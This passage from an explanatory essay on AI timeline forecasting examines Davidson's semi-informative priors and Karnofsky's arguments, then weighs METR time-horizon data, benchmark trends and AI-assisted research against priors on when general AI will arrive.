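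The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson gave them the least weight, because proving a theorem isn't much like building general AI. He considered all four arguments weak. Taking them together, he favored a chance of success in the first year between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That guess gave about a 4% chance of general AI by 2036.

The start date matters less than one might expect, because far more technological progress happens in a modern year than in an ancient one. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, that adds almost 7,000 failed years and lowers the chance to 0.2%. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 counted as only 140 to 220 modern years, and a first-year chance of 1/300 then gave a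 result of about 3%.

### Counting researchers or computation

A few dozen people worked on AI in 1960, and far more do now. Davidson therefore also tried counting attempts by the amount of work done, treating every 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. He used percentages because research seems to get harder as a field grows, so a thousand extra years of work achieve less in a large field than in a small one.

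If AI research had grown like American research in general, at 4.3% a year, this would have made no difference, because Davidson set the chance per attempt so that it wouldn't. But he estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half ordinary years' worth of attempts. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 160, and the 16 years to 2036 as 40. With an m of 300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, double the earlier figure. The increase is less than two and a half times because the past failures also count for more.

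Davidson got a still higher figure by counting an attempt each time the record for computation, the number of arithmetic steps used to train an AI system, rose by 1%. Computation had become about 100 billion times cheaper since 1956, and companies were also spending much more on it, so he expected a great many attempts by 2036.

He estimated the chance per attempt in several ways, one of which spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude of computation. The lower limit is the computation needed to run something like a human brain for two weeks, about 10^21 steps, since developers would need at least that long to test the system. The upper limit is a rough estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 steps. If we reserve a 20% chance that more than the upper limit is needed, each of the 20 orders of magnitude between the limits gets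 4%.

By 2020 the largest system, OpenAI's GPT-3, had covered about 2.7 of the tenfold increases in computation without becoming general AI. At 4% for each increase, that leaves 89% of the original probability. If the largest training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and computation became another 100 times cheaper, developers would cover about 3.3 more increases. The chance of general AI by 2036 would then be 3.3 × 4% / 89%, or 15%. If the run cost $100 billion, the chance would be 29%.

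Davidson's estimate based on computation was about 15%, averaged over several methods and both levels of spending. His lower spending assumption soon proved too low, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Faster spending makes an early arrival more likely, but it also means developers have already tried more of the range of computation without success.

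To reach a final figure, Davidson gave about equal weight to methods based on years, researchers and computation, and set aside 10% for the possibility that general AI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of any method that gave general AI a high probability of arriving by 2020.

| General AI by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

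The 8% is now out of date even by Davidson's own method, because it assumed only that nobody had built general AI by 2020. Davidson calculated that if there was still none by 2025, the central figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Most of a fall like this comes from having fewer years left. In the simplest version, with m set to 300, the chance of arrival by 2036 drops from 4.2% in 2020 to 2.6% in 2026, and the evidence from six more years without general AI accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of that drop.

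### Objections to the method

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report before it came out, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state all their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout and make the reader dig for them (Hanson 2020, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*). This is a fair warning about any method with this many inputs. A reader who sees only "8% by 2036" can't tell that it rests on a first-year chance of 1/300, which Davidson called highly subjective.

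A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the report, raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for general AI, let alone to give that trial a probability and derive all the later ones from it, and concluded that the method was useless.

It's true that nothing in 1957 could be called the first attempt to build general AI, but Anna doesn't need to think about 1957. She can ask how often a serious scientific field achieves one of its central aims within 100 years. If she thinks this happens about a quarter of the time, the formula gives an m of roughly 300. The question is meaningful, though it is vague and she may answer it badly.

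The method also makes the first year the most likely one, which can't be right for something as complicated as general AI. Davidson tried a version in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks. This makes success in the early years very unlikely, so if the chance for the first 100 years stays the same, success in the later years becomes more likely. The chance of arrival by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with 100. This version assumes nothing about how many tasks researchers have already finished. A sceptic who could show that many remain would get a lower figure, but showing that would require evidence about AI.

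One reader of the report defended Laplace's rule, arguing that a high first-year chance was perhaps reasonable in 1956 because the founders of the field were very optimistic. Davidson agreed that their optimism was some reason to start higher, though not as high as 50%.

Starting that high strangely leaves anyone who also thinks general AI might be impossible more sceptical after decades of failure. Suppose Anna gives impossibility a 20% chance in 1956 and uses Laplace's rule for the other 80%. Seventy years of failure are so surprising under Laplace's rule that by 2026 she is 95% sure that general AI is impossible, and gives it less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2036. If she had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, she would now be only 30% sure that it is impossible, and would give it about a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. This is a good reason to avoid both Laplace's starting point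 and the conclusion it leads Anna to.

Davidson has also admitted that he may have chosen a low range partly because he knew nobody had built general AI yet. If so, he counted the same failures twice, once in choosing m and again in n, and his figures are too low.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared several forecasting models and rated Davidson's the best of those that don't use details of the technology. These models gave later dates than those that do. Epoch's rating is some support for using Davidson's figures as a starting point, though his method may still be rough.

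### Karnofsky on "too wild"

Many people never choose a reference class, because general AI in the near future seems too wild to believe without extremely good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what could justify this reaction, which he had once shared. He noted that much of the research he relied on came from his own organization.

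Karnofsky was defending forecasts about AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of developing such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky suggested that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we think of all the startups that never grew that large. If someone says college will be obsolete in ten years, we think of how many centuries it has lasted. Each comparison supplies a prior, and the speaker then has to explain what is different this time. Karnofsky thus replaced a vague demand for proof with several competing priors that people can examine one at a time.

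Karnofsky thought there was a 15–30% chance that AI would make this the most important century in history. But only one century can be the most important, so the prior for any one of them falls as the number of centuries grows. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, depending on when we start counting humans. If civilization lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions, and the prior for any one of them is below 1 in 10 million.

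Karnofsky answered that we already know this century isn't typical. If civilization will last for billions of years, we live at its beginning, when events may have the largest effects. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. He thought it reasonable to expect a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about 1 chance in 1,000. That is still far below 15–30%, and he acknowledged that he needed other evidence to make up the difference.

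A critic objected that "AI will transform the world this century" and "this is the most important century" are very different claims. The industrial revolution transformed the world but was not the last thing to do so, and the same could be true of AI. Karnofsky replied that he had given the two claims separate probabilities. Because the claims differ, Anna can learn very little about when general AI will arrive from a prior of 1 in 1,000 that this is the most important century. Someone who uses that prior to dismiss general AI by 2036 is arguing against a stronger claim than the one she is considering.

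The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky thought general AI might raise that to 100% a year or more, and growth has never come close to that rate. He considered the lack of precedent a reasonable objection to forecasts of such AI, especially forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

Karnofsky replied that "the economy never changes that fast" is true of the last 200 years but much less clearly true of the last 10,000. Growth was much slower before the industrial revolution, and over thousands of years it has mostly sped up. One study that extended this long trend projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky didn't treat this as a forecast, and the study's author warned that the model fitted the industrial revolution poorly.

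A critic read the same history differently. Since 1965 the world economy has doubled three times, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Growth had never slowed over three doublings before, so its fastest period may be behind us. Karnofsky agreed that this was important. He said he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5–10% if economic trends were all he had to go on, and that his higher figure came from evidence about AI. So he and the critic had fairly similar priors, and disagreed mainly about how the evidence about AI should change them.

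Karnofsky concluded that there had been only one period of excessive hopes for general AI, although sceptics often say that excited technologists have always thought it was close. He cited a review of the history which found that this had mainly been true between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come in the medium term, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

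Even one such period is a reason to trust enthusiastic experts less, but Anna should not count it twice. If she has already lowered her probability because 70 years of research failed, she has largely accounted for the broken promises of the 1960s. All she can still learn from them is how far to believe the people who make such promises.

Karnofsky had a more general worry about rules like "disbelieve anyone who says that their cause is hugely important" or "disbelieve whatever sounds wild". Presumably some people will live in the most important century. He argued that a rule is dangerous if it would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't, and that we shouldn't assume overwhelming evidence will always turn up in time to correct the mistake.

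This is a good argument against refusing to look at evidence, but a weaker one against starting with a low probability. If people in each of 1,000 centuries concluded that theirs wasn't the most important, they would be right in 999 of them. The rule is still dangerous, because the one mistake might do great harm, which matters for deciding when to act, and because people may keep applying the rule after the evidence has changed. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and updates properly avoids the second danger.

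Karnofsky wrote that Davidson's figures weren't much lower than his own, and that there wasn't an enormous burden of proof. For 2036 that is clearly right, since his 10% was close to Davidson's 8%. The gap is larger for 2100. Moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, which is a significant burden but well short of an enormous one.

### Choosing between reference classes

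Anna's first probability now depends on which past cases she compares general AI with. The English logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything we want to predict belongs to many groups at once, and that the outcome can be much more common in some of these groups than in others. Suppose Clara is 40, cycles to work and smokes. An insurer estimating how long she will live gets one figure from people her age, a higher one from cyclists and a lower one from smokers.

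Alexander shows that people can reach opposite estimates of the same AI risk by counting different past events. To estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, one person might count the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture. None of them killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. Another might count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human-like one. Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Members of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and advise against it because neither side can win.

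People can choose comparisons for arrival dates in the same way. Davidson's reviewers proposed comparing general AI with the wild ambitions of the ancient world, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, most of which are still unfulfilled. They also proposed comparing it with inventions like the computer and the airplane, for which one could measure the time from the first idea to the first working machine. A reader of Karnofsky's essay mentioned a comparison that sceptics like, with religious groups that expected some unseen force to sweep society away and were all wrong.

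Refusing to choose a reference class doesn't help Anna, who still needs a number. A class is a better guide if whatever made its members succeed or fail also applies to general AI. Alchemists failed to make gold because no chemical reaction can turn one element into another. Alchemy would be a good comparison if general AI were impossible for some similar reason, but human brains already do this kind of work. The religious groups weren't building anything, so their record is a better guide to how easily people believe in a coming transformation than to how long engineers take to produce one.

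The estimate also depends on how the class was chosen. A list of only successful inventions will always make invention look easy, and a list of only unfulfilled ancient ambitions will make it look hopeless. The reviewers' list of ancient ambitions also included flying to the Moon, which looked as hopeless as the rest until 1969. A fair class has to include both successes and failures, and whoever chooses it should decide what belongs before counting them.

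A narrower class resembles general AI more closely but has fewer members. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Clara's insurer can follow this advice because it has records of thousands of 40-year-old smokers. The advice works less well for technologies that would transform nearly all work, since Davidson could count at most two, and perhaps neither was as large a change as general AI would be. A broad class such as ambitious scientific projects has more members, but they differ so much that their average may be a poor guide to any one of them.

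Davidson recommended using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance. This limits the disagreement without removing it. If we count each calendar year as one attempt, his range of first-year chances, from 1/3,000 to 1/50, gives a probability between 0.3% and 8% that general AI arrives by 2036. A sceptic who wants 0.01%, or a claimant who wants 50%, can't reach that figure by choosing among these classes and has to bring a new class or evidence about AI itself.

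Davidson also suggested a way to test the method. Researchers could collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, choose reference classes for them using only what people knew then, and work out a probability for each. If about one in ten of the technologies given a 10% probability had arrived on time, and about half of those given a 50% probability, Anna would have a much better reason to trust the method with general AI.

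## How much evidence each side owes, and what 2025 and 2026 changed

Once Anna has a prior, she can work out how much evidence it should take to change her mind. Suppose she adopts Davidson's original 8% for general AI by 2036. (That figure is now too high even by his own method, but it works as an illustration.) Her odds are 0.08 to 0.92, or 1 to 11.5. To reach 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, she needs evidence that is 11.5 times as probable if general AI will arrive by 2036 as it is if it won't.

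The astronomer Carl Sagan made famous the slogan "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which is a rough version of this arithmetic. The lower the prior odds, the higher the likelihood ratio has to be. But a claim is extraordinary in this sense only if it was improbable beforehand, regardless of its importance. The death of a 100-year-old king would be momentous for his country, but nobody would need extraordinary evidence to believe it. Karnofsky accepted the slogan and replied that transformative AI in the next few decades isn't as extraordinary a claim as people might think.

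Extraordinary evidence needn't be spectacular. Clara's lottery ticket had a one in ten million chance of winning, but if she finds its number on the lottery's website and checks it twice, she can be nearly certain that she has won. The website is strong evidence because it would almost never show her number if she had lost.

A confident denial needs evidence too. For Anna to go from 8% to 1 in 10,000, her odds have to fall from 1:11.5 to 1:9,999. That takes evidence about 870 times as probable if general AI isn't coming by 2036 as if it is.

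| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 99% | Ratio needed, the other way, to fall to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.5 | 1,140 | 870 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,800 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 98,900 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 990,000 | 1 |

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) separate people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it only likely. They conclude that the first group has a formidable argumentative burden. The table supports their conclusion, since someone who starts at 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of over 1,000 to become 99% sure. But lowering the estimate from 8% to 1 in 10,000 takes nearly as much evidence in the other direction, and raising it to 50% takes far less.

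### Below 1 in 10,000

One commenter on an online forum put the chance of general AI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of it within seven years at well under 0.1%.

Bouchard argued that general AI will need a new approach, and that even if somebody found one soon, seven years would be too short to turn it into a working system. General AI, as Bouchard defines it, has to learn from as few examples as people do, and today's systems need vastly more. Enlarging language models seems to be bringing smaller gains, and suitable training data may run out. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that software can grade, which leaves out much of what people do at work. In a trial by METR, programmers took 19% longer with AI assistants than without.

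The commenter added that most experts don't share the short timelines common on the forum, and that the *AI 2027* model depends heavily on its authors' guesses. The commenter also complained that some newcomers to AI safety had never considered that the current kind of model might not lead to general AI. That complaint is about the people who hold the view, so it is very weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. The other points are good reasons for a low probability.

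They don't easily lower the probability to 1 in 10,000, though. General AI could arrive by 2035 through improvements to present methods or through a new approach. Suppose Ben is 99% sure that present methods will fall short and, if they do, 99% sure that no new approach will succeed in time. Even with that much confidence, the chance that general AI arrives by 2035 is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. To get below 1 in 10,000, he would have to be about 99.995% sure of each. Bouchard cites a survey in which around three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models would lead to general AI. This supports Ben's first opinion but isn't enough to justify being 99.995% sure of it.

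Ben also has to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. Bouchard claimed to be more than 95% confident that the chance was below 0.1%. Suppose the confidence is exactly 95%, and the chance is 8% if the reasoning is wrong. The remaining 5% then contributes 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%, which is already four times Bouchard's 0.1% limit.

A critic asked Bouchard to imagine being told in 2018 that an obscure idea from a paper or two would, within seven years, produce systems that could pass doctoral exams in every field. That prediction would have sounded absurd. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced general AI. That's a fair reply to someone who is sure a new approach would succeed in seven years. But one approach that made a lot of progress without producing general AI is no evidence that fewer than one in a thousand new approaches would produce it in that time.

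The remaining way to defend a probability below 1 in 10,000 is to start from a much lower prior. The commenter compared general AI arriving this year to hostile aliens arriving this year, and someone who starts with a prior that low needs no further evidence to stay below 1 in 10,000. But the prior also needs defending. In the simplest version of Davidson's method, it implies that about 100,000 years of research would have only an even chance of success.

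On the other side, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. Uncertainty alone justifies neither 1% nor 50%. For general AI, though, Davidson's first-year chance of 1/300 gives 5/374, or 1.3%, over five years, so a prior of about that size is easy to defend. The prior for superintelligence should be somewhat lower because it is harder to achieve.

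### Whether the burden has moved

Toner recalled that even modest forecasts like Anna's 8% once needed a long defense. In April 2025, she argued in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that "long" timelines had become remarkably short, and that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring. Around the same time, a researcher at Epoch AI who expected automating all remote work to take around 20 years observed that people often treated timelines of one to ten years as a default that others had to argue against.

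Readers disputed this. One thought the burden was still on people who argue for fast timelines, or at least that nobody should be sure which side is more credible. This reader cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe current approaches would achieve general AI, and a study in which expert forecasters remained sceptical after hearing the arguments. Another objected that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew in tech circles, and mentioned the laughing physicists. This reader admitted that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but said people in tech might not know how hard the physics is.

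Toner's observation and these replies can all be true, because each group expects people to defend whatever most of its members doubt. If Anna moves from a physics conference to an AI company, her only new evidence about when general AI will arrive is what she learns from the people there.

She should give their beliefs some weight if they know things she doesn't. But the 76% were judging whether current approaches would be enough, and a researcher can doubt that and still expect somebody to find a better approach by 2032. The sceptical forecasters' views are more directly relevant, because they were judging the risk itself and had heard the other side.

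### From a wide forecast to a narrow one

If people in the AI field now expect general AI much sooner, they ought to be able to say what changed their minds. In an argument about this on an online forum, one commenter said that 10 or 20 years ago both participants would rightly have spread their expectations over a very wide range of dates. That commenter had since raised their estimate of the chance of general AI within five or ten years from under 2% to about 5%. The other seemed to have moved much further, and the first wanted to know which evidence had ruled out so many of the later dates.

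The first gave an example, which is easier to follow with dates. Suppose that in 2020 Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that general AI will arrive after 2035, more than 15 years away. In 2025 she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will arrive in less than ten years, which means by 2035. Her probability that it will arrive by 2035 has risen from 20% to 50%.

We can treat evidence as ruling out possibilities. The 20% that Clara gave to the early dates can't grow, so it can equal the share left for the later dates only if they lose at least 60 of their 80 percentage points. When the two shares are equal, her odds on an early date have moved from 1:4 to 1:1, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.

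The ratio is "at least 4" because part of the 20% covered 2020 to 2025, which passed without general AI. If that part was 4 points, 16 are left for the early dates. The probability of the later dates must fall from 80 points to 16 to match, so the rest of the evidence must supply a ratio of 80/16, or 5.

Striking out 60% of the possibilities takes a ratio of 4, which is smaller than the 6 that Anna got from a light in her kitchen. The first commenter was right to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't have to be overwhelming. A narrower forecast needs more evidence. If Clara had raised her probability of arrival by 2035 from 20% to 90%, the ratio would have been 36.

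The second commenter thought the evidence was obvious, because AI systems could already do almost all the mental work people spend their time on, or would be able to after a few more doublings on METR's measure of task length. The first objected that this didn't show that researchers had the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery. The first commenter also thought that systems still needed far more examples than people do, and that, to nearly everyone's surprise, a system could do well on many technical tasks without much general intelligence.

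That surprise counts against the first commenter's view. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable such performance was if general AI was still decades away. If Clara would have said 20% in 2020, she has to use that figure, even if the performance looks easy to explain now. But she also has to count what the first commenter noticed, such as how many examples these systems need, which is evidence for a later date.

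### Predicting that a trend will break

The two commenters also discussed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1995 it would have taken some confidence to predict that this would continue. One commenter tentatively suggested that the burden of proof still lay more with anyone who said it would stop. But Moore's law had to end eventually, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

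Who owes evidence depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast goes. Suppose all Anna knows about a trend is that it has held for seven years. Laplace's rule gives it a 73% chance of holding for three more years and a 44% chance of holding for ten more. So anyone who says it will break within three years owes her a reason, as does anyone who says it will last another ten.

Knowing what causes a trend is a better guide to whether it will continue than counting the years it has lasted. A sceptic pointed out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, while the whole world produces about $111 trillion a year, so nobody needs to prove that this trend will break. Supporters of short timelines reply that they only need it to continue for another year or two, by which time the revenue would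 be hard to explain without very capable AI. They would still have to show that the revenue came from general AI and not from many narrower uses.

People who expect progress to continue often say that when one method runs out, another takes over. Fisher and Severini explain that the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but the next one keeps overall progress exponential. Similar reasoning has failed before. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the rate at which coal output was doubling, applied the same law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

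In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi asked what justifies inferring from AI systems' success at many new tasks that they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. His opponent, Abram, had noted that language models went from writing at roughly an elementary-school level in 2018 to a graduate-school level in 2024, and thought it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped around the human level. Tsvi answered that they might stop at just that level because they learn from text written by people.

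Abram conceded that this defeated his original argument, and gave a better one. Developers had already got past such a limit twice, first by training models on people's judgments of their answers, then by rewarding reasoning that led to answers a computer could check. The second method lets a model learn from solutions that no person wrote. That is a reason to expect progress to continue in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to expect it in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

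A sceptic doesn't have to predict a break in the trend. Tsvi could accept that AI will keep improving at the tasks people measure and still deny that this leads to general AI by 2035. Claimants have to defend both the trend and the claim that it leads to general AI by then.

### Longer tasks and higher scores

People most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

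| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

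In 2025 METR estimated that if the trend continued, the horizon would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would take about 3.8 doublings. Anthropic has since put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would bring the date forward to about May 2027.

This doesn't establish when general AI will arrive. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks in METR's set, and it may do much worse on work that software can't grade. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the measurements can't show whether the trend continued after March. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it misguided to use the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, found so many errors in METR's method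 that he thought the graph should change nobody's mind.

Witkin's position amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. To agree, Anna would have to think that AI was just as likely to go from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours whether or not general AI was near. If she instead gives progress this fast a 70% chance in a world where general AI will exist by 2036 and a 30% chance in one where it won't, the ratio is 2.3 and her credence rises from 8% to 17%.

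*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptical post from 2025, objected that the graph had few points and that even a straight extrapolation didn't put general AI before 2030. Its author thought that inventing important new ideas takes a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, which pointed to a date between the mid-2030s and 2040. One of the people behind *AI 2027* replied that the graph had been a slight relief, because he had expected even faster progress. The same graph was among the few things that had moved the sceptic towards an earlier date, which shows that evidence can push two people in opposite directions when their expectations start on either side of it.

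The sceptic also said that new insights from language models would do the most to change his mind, and that METR's results holding up would help. In 2026 he added a note to the top of the post, "It looks like I was wrong!" He didn't say there which part was wrong, but few people in this debate have set themselves a test in advance and then reported failing it.

He had also believed that progress was slowing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no sign of this. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen by around 15 points a year. The index is good evidence against a stall, but no score on it marks general AI, so Anna can't use it to estimate how many years away general AI is.

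Some abilities that sceptics considered out of reach arrived quickly. In October 2025 Bouchard suggested that a language model was sure to fail at a video game it had never seen. This was still true in March 2026, when ARC Prize released its set of unfamiliar games and the best score was about 0.5%. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% through the same plain interface. Bouchard had also observed that no language model had produced a new scientific discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others might contain errors.

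These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine what they have memorized, but weaker evidence that general AI is close. A game has fixed rules and a proof is either valid or not, so a system can practise both with a clear signal of success, which most office work doesn't provide.

### AI that helps to build AI

If AI did most of the work of improving AI, progress might speed up enough to make the older trends irrelevant. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made the second estimate with its own models, and it has a stake in the result.

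Writing code is only part of research. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists other parts, such as deciding which experiments to run and noticing which conceptual problems matter, and holds that current systems haven't shown these abilities. Suppose a researcher spends half of her time coding, and AI does 80% of that coding without taking any of her time. She saves 40% of her time, so she works about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). Even if AI did all of the coding, she would only work twice as fast.

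That is close to the rough doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic. A doubling alone has little effect on a prior like Davidson's. With his first-year chance of 1/300, counting each of the next ten years as two raises the probability of general AI by 2036 from 2.6% to about 5% (20/389). The forecasters who took METR's finding as strong evidence for an early date must expect the speed to keep rising as AI takes over the rest of the work.

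Some evidence suggests that AI hasn't yet taken over the harder parts of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Outside the laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

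All this is consistent with general AI arriving in 2030, since people would still be doing the hardest parts of research four years earlier, but also with the start of a long stall. Two case studies are too few to tell which is happening, and the companies' figures mostly cover the part of research that AI was always likely to take over first.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects that many recent claims of short timelines offer stories and improvised models but no evidence. Evidence here means the kind policymakers ask for when they choose between programs. Neither side may ever have that kind of evidence before general AI arrives. But Anna only needs observations that are more probable on one view than on the other, and there were many of those in 2025 and 2026.

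She can't simply multiply the three ratios together, because all three pieces of evidence largely reflect the same fact, that AI has become much better at computer work with checkable answers. If she gave ratios of 2.3 to the time horizons, 2 to Epoch's index and 2 to the coding figures, the product would be 9.2, and her 8% would become 44%. If she treats them as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, she gets 21%. The premise that neither side has strong evidence is then still roughly true of someone who wants to be nearly certain of an early date. But it is a poor defense of an estimate of 1 in 10,000, because anyone who holds that estimate now has to explain why this evidence shouldn't change it.

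### How forecasts have fared

Another way to judge the two sides is by their earlier predictions. Optimists have made some conspicuous mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, predicted that AI would do all of radiologists' work by 2021, but hospitals still employ them. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, but his original words sound like a claim about code in general, and that claim was false.

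Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Forethought reports that a few years ago, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace people in 99% of remote jobs was 2027. He then moved to a later date, while Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who had expected a much longer wait, moved to an earlier one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and by November the project had moved its dates earlier.

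Larger groups have mostly had to move their forecasts earlier. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until general AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, when the passage of time alone would have brought it down to 45. A careful forecaster can't tell in advance which way new evidence will move her forecast, so a change this large suggests that the first forecast was much too late or that the later one is an overreaction. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

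Interest rates partly reflect what investors expect. The sceptical post on METR's graph argued that if general AI were coming by 2030, rates would already be very high. A commenter replied that the institutions that move prices mostly don't think about general AI, and would act the same whether it was 5 or 20 years away. If so, interest rates give a likelihood ratio near 1. The post's author agreed that they weren't reliable evidence.

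A count of hits and misses also ignores how confident each forecaster was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, and another gives 1%. If one exists by then, the first forecaster will have given the actual outcome 60 times the probability that the second did. If none does, the second will have given the outcome about 2.5 times the probability that the first did (99% against 40%). That result would be a modest reason to trust the second forecaster more, and people who had treated the first one's 60% as a promise would read too much into it.

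## Wide and imprecise probabilities

Anna's probability of general AI by 2036 rose from 8% to either 21% or 44%, depending on how she counted the evidence of 2025 and 2026. She may well doubt that she should state a single probability. She could express that doubt by keeping exact probabilities but spreading them over many years. She could also give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 30%, without picking a number within it.

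People easily confuse wide probabilities with imprecise ones. "There is an 80% chance that general AI will arrive between 2029 and 2126" is wide because it gives a large range of dates, but someone who says it can still have an exact probability for arrival by 2036. "The chance of general AI by 2036 is somewhere between 1% and 30%" is imprecise because it gives a range of probabilities for a single date.

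### Broad timelines

In an essay that Forethought published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability widely over possible dates, rather than hold short or long timelines, because well-informed people still disagree. To settle on a narrow range of years, Anna would have to think it very unlikely that some of her equals see the matter more clearly than she does, although among equals this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

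Ord adds that the forecasters themselves are unsure. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts had an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. In each of the leading forecasts Epoch AI collected in 2023, the dates for a 10% chance and a 90% chance were at least 50 years apart.

These forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so no single year sums them up. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term, the next one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

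A wide distribution doesn't entitle people to pick the date they like best. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Someone who assumes by default that general AI won't arrive soon, because the experts are unsure, makes the same mistake.

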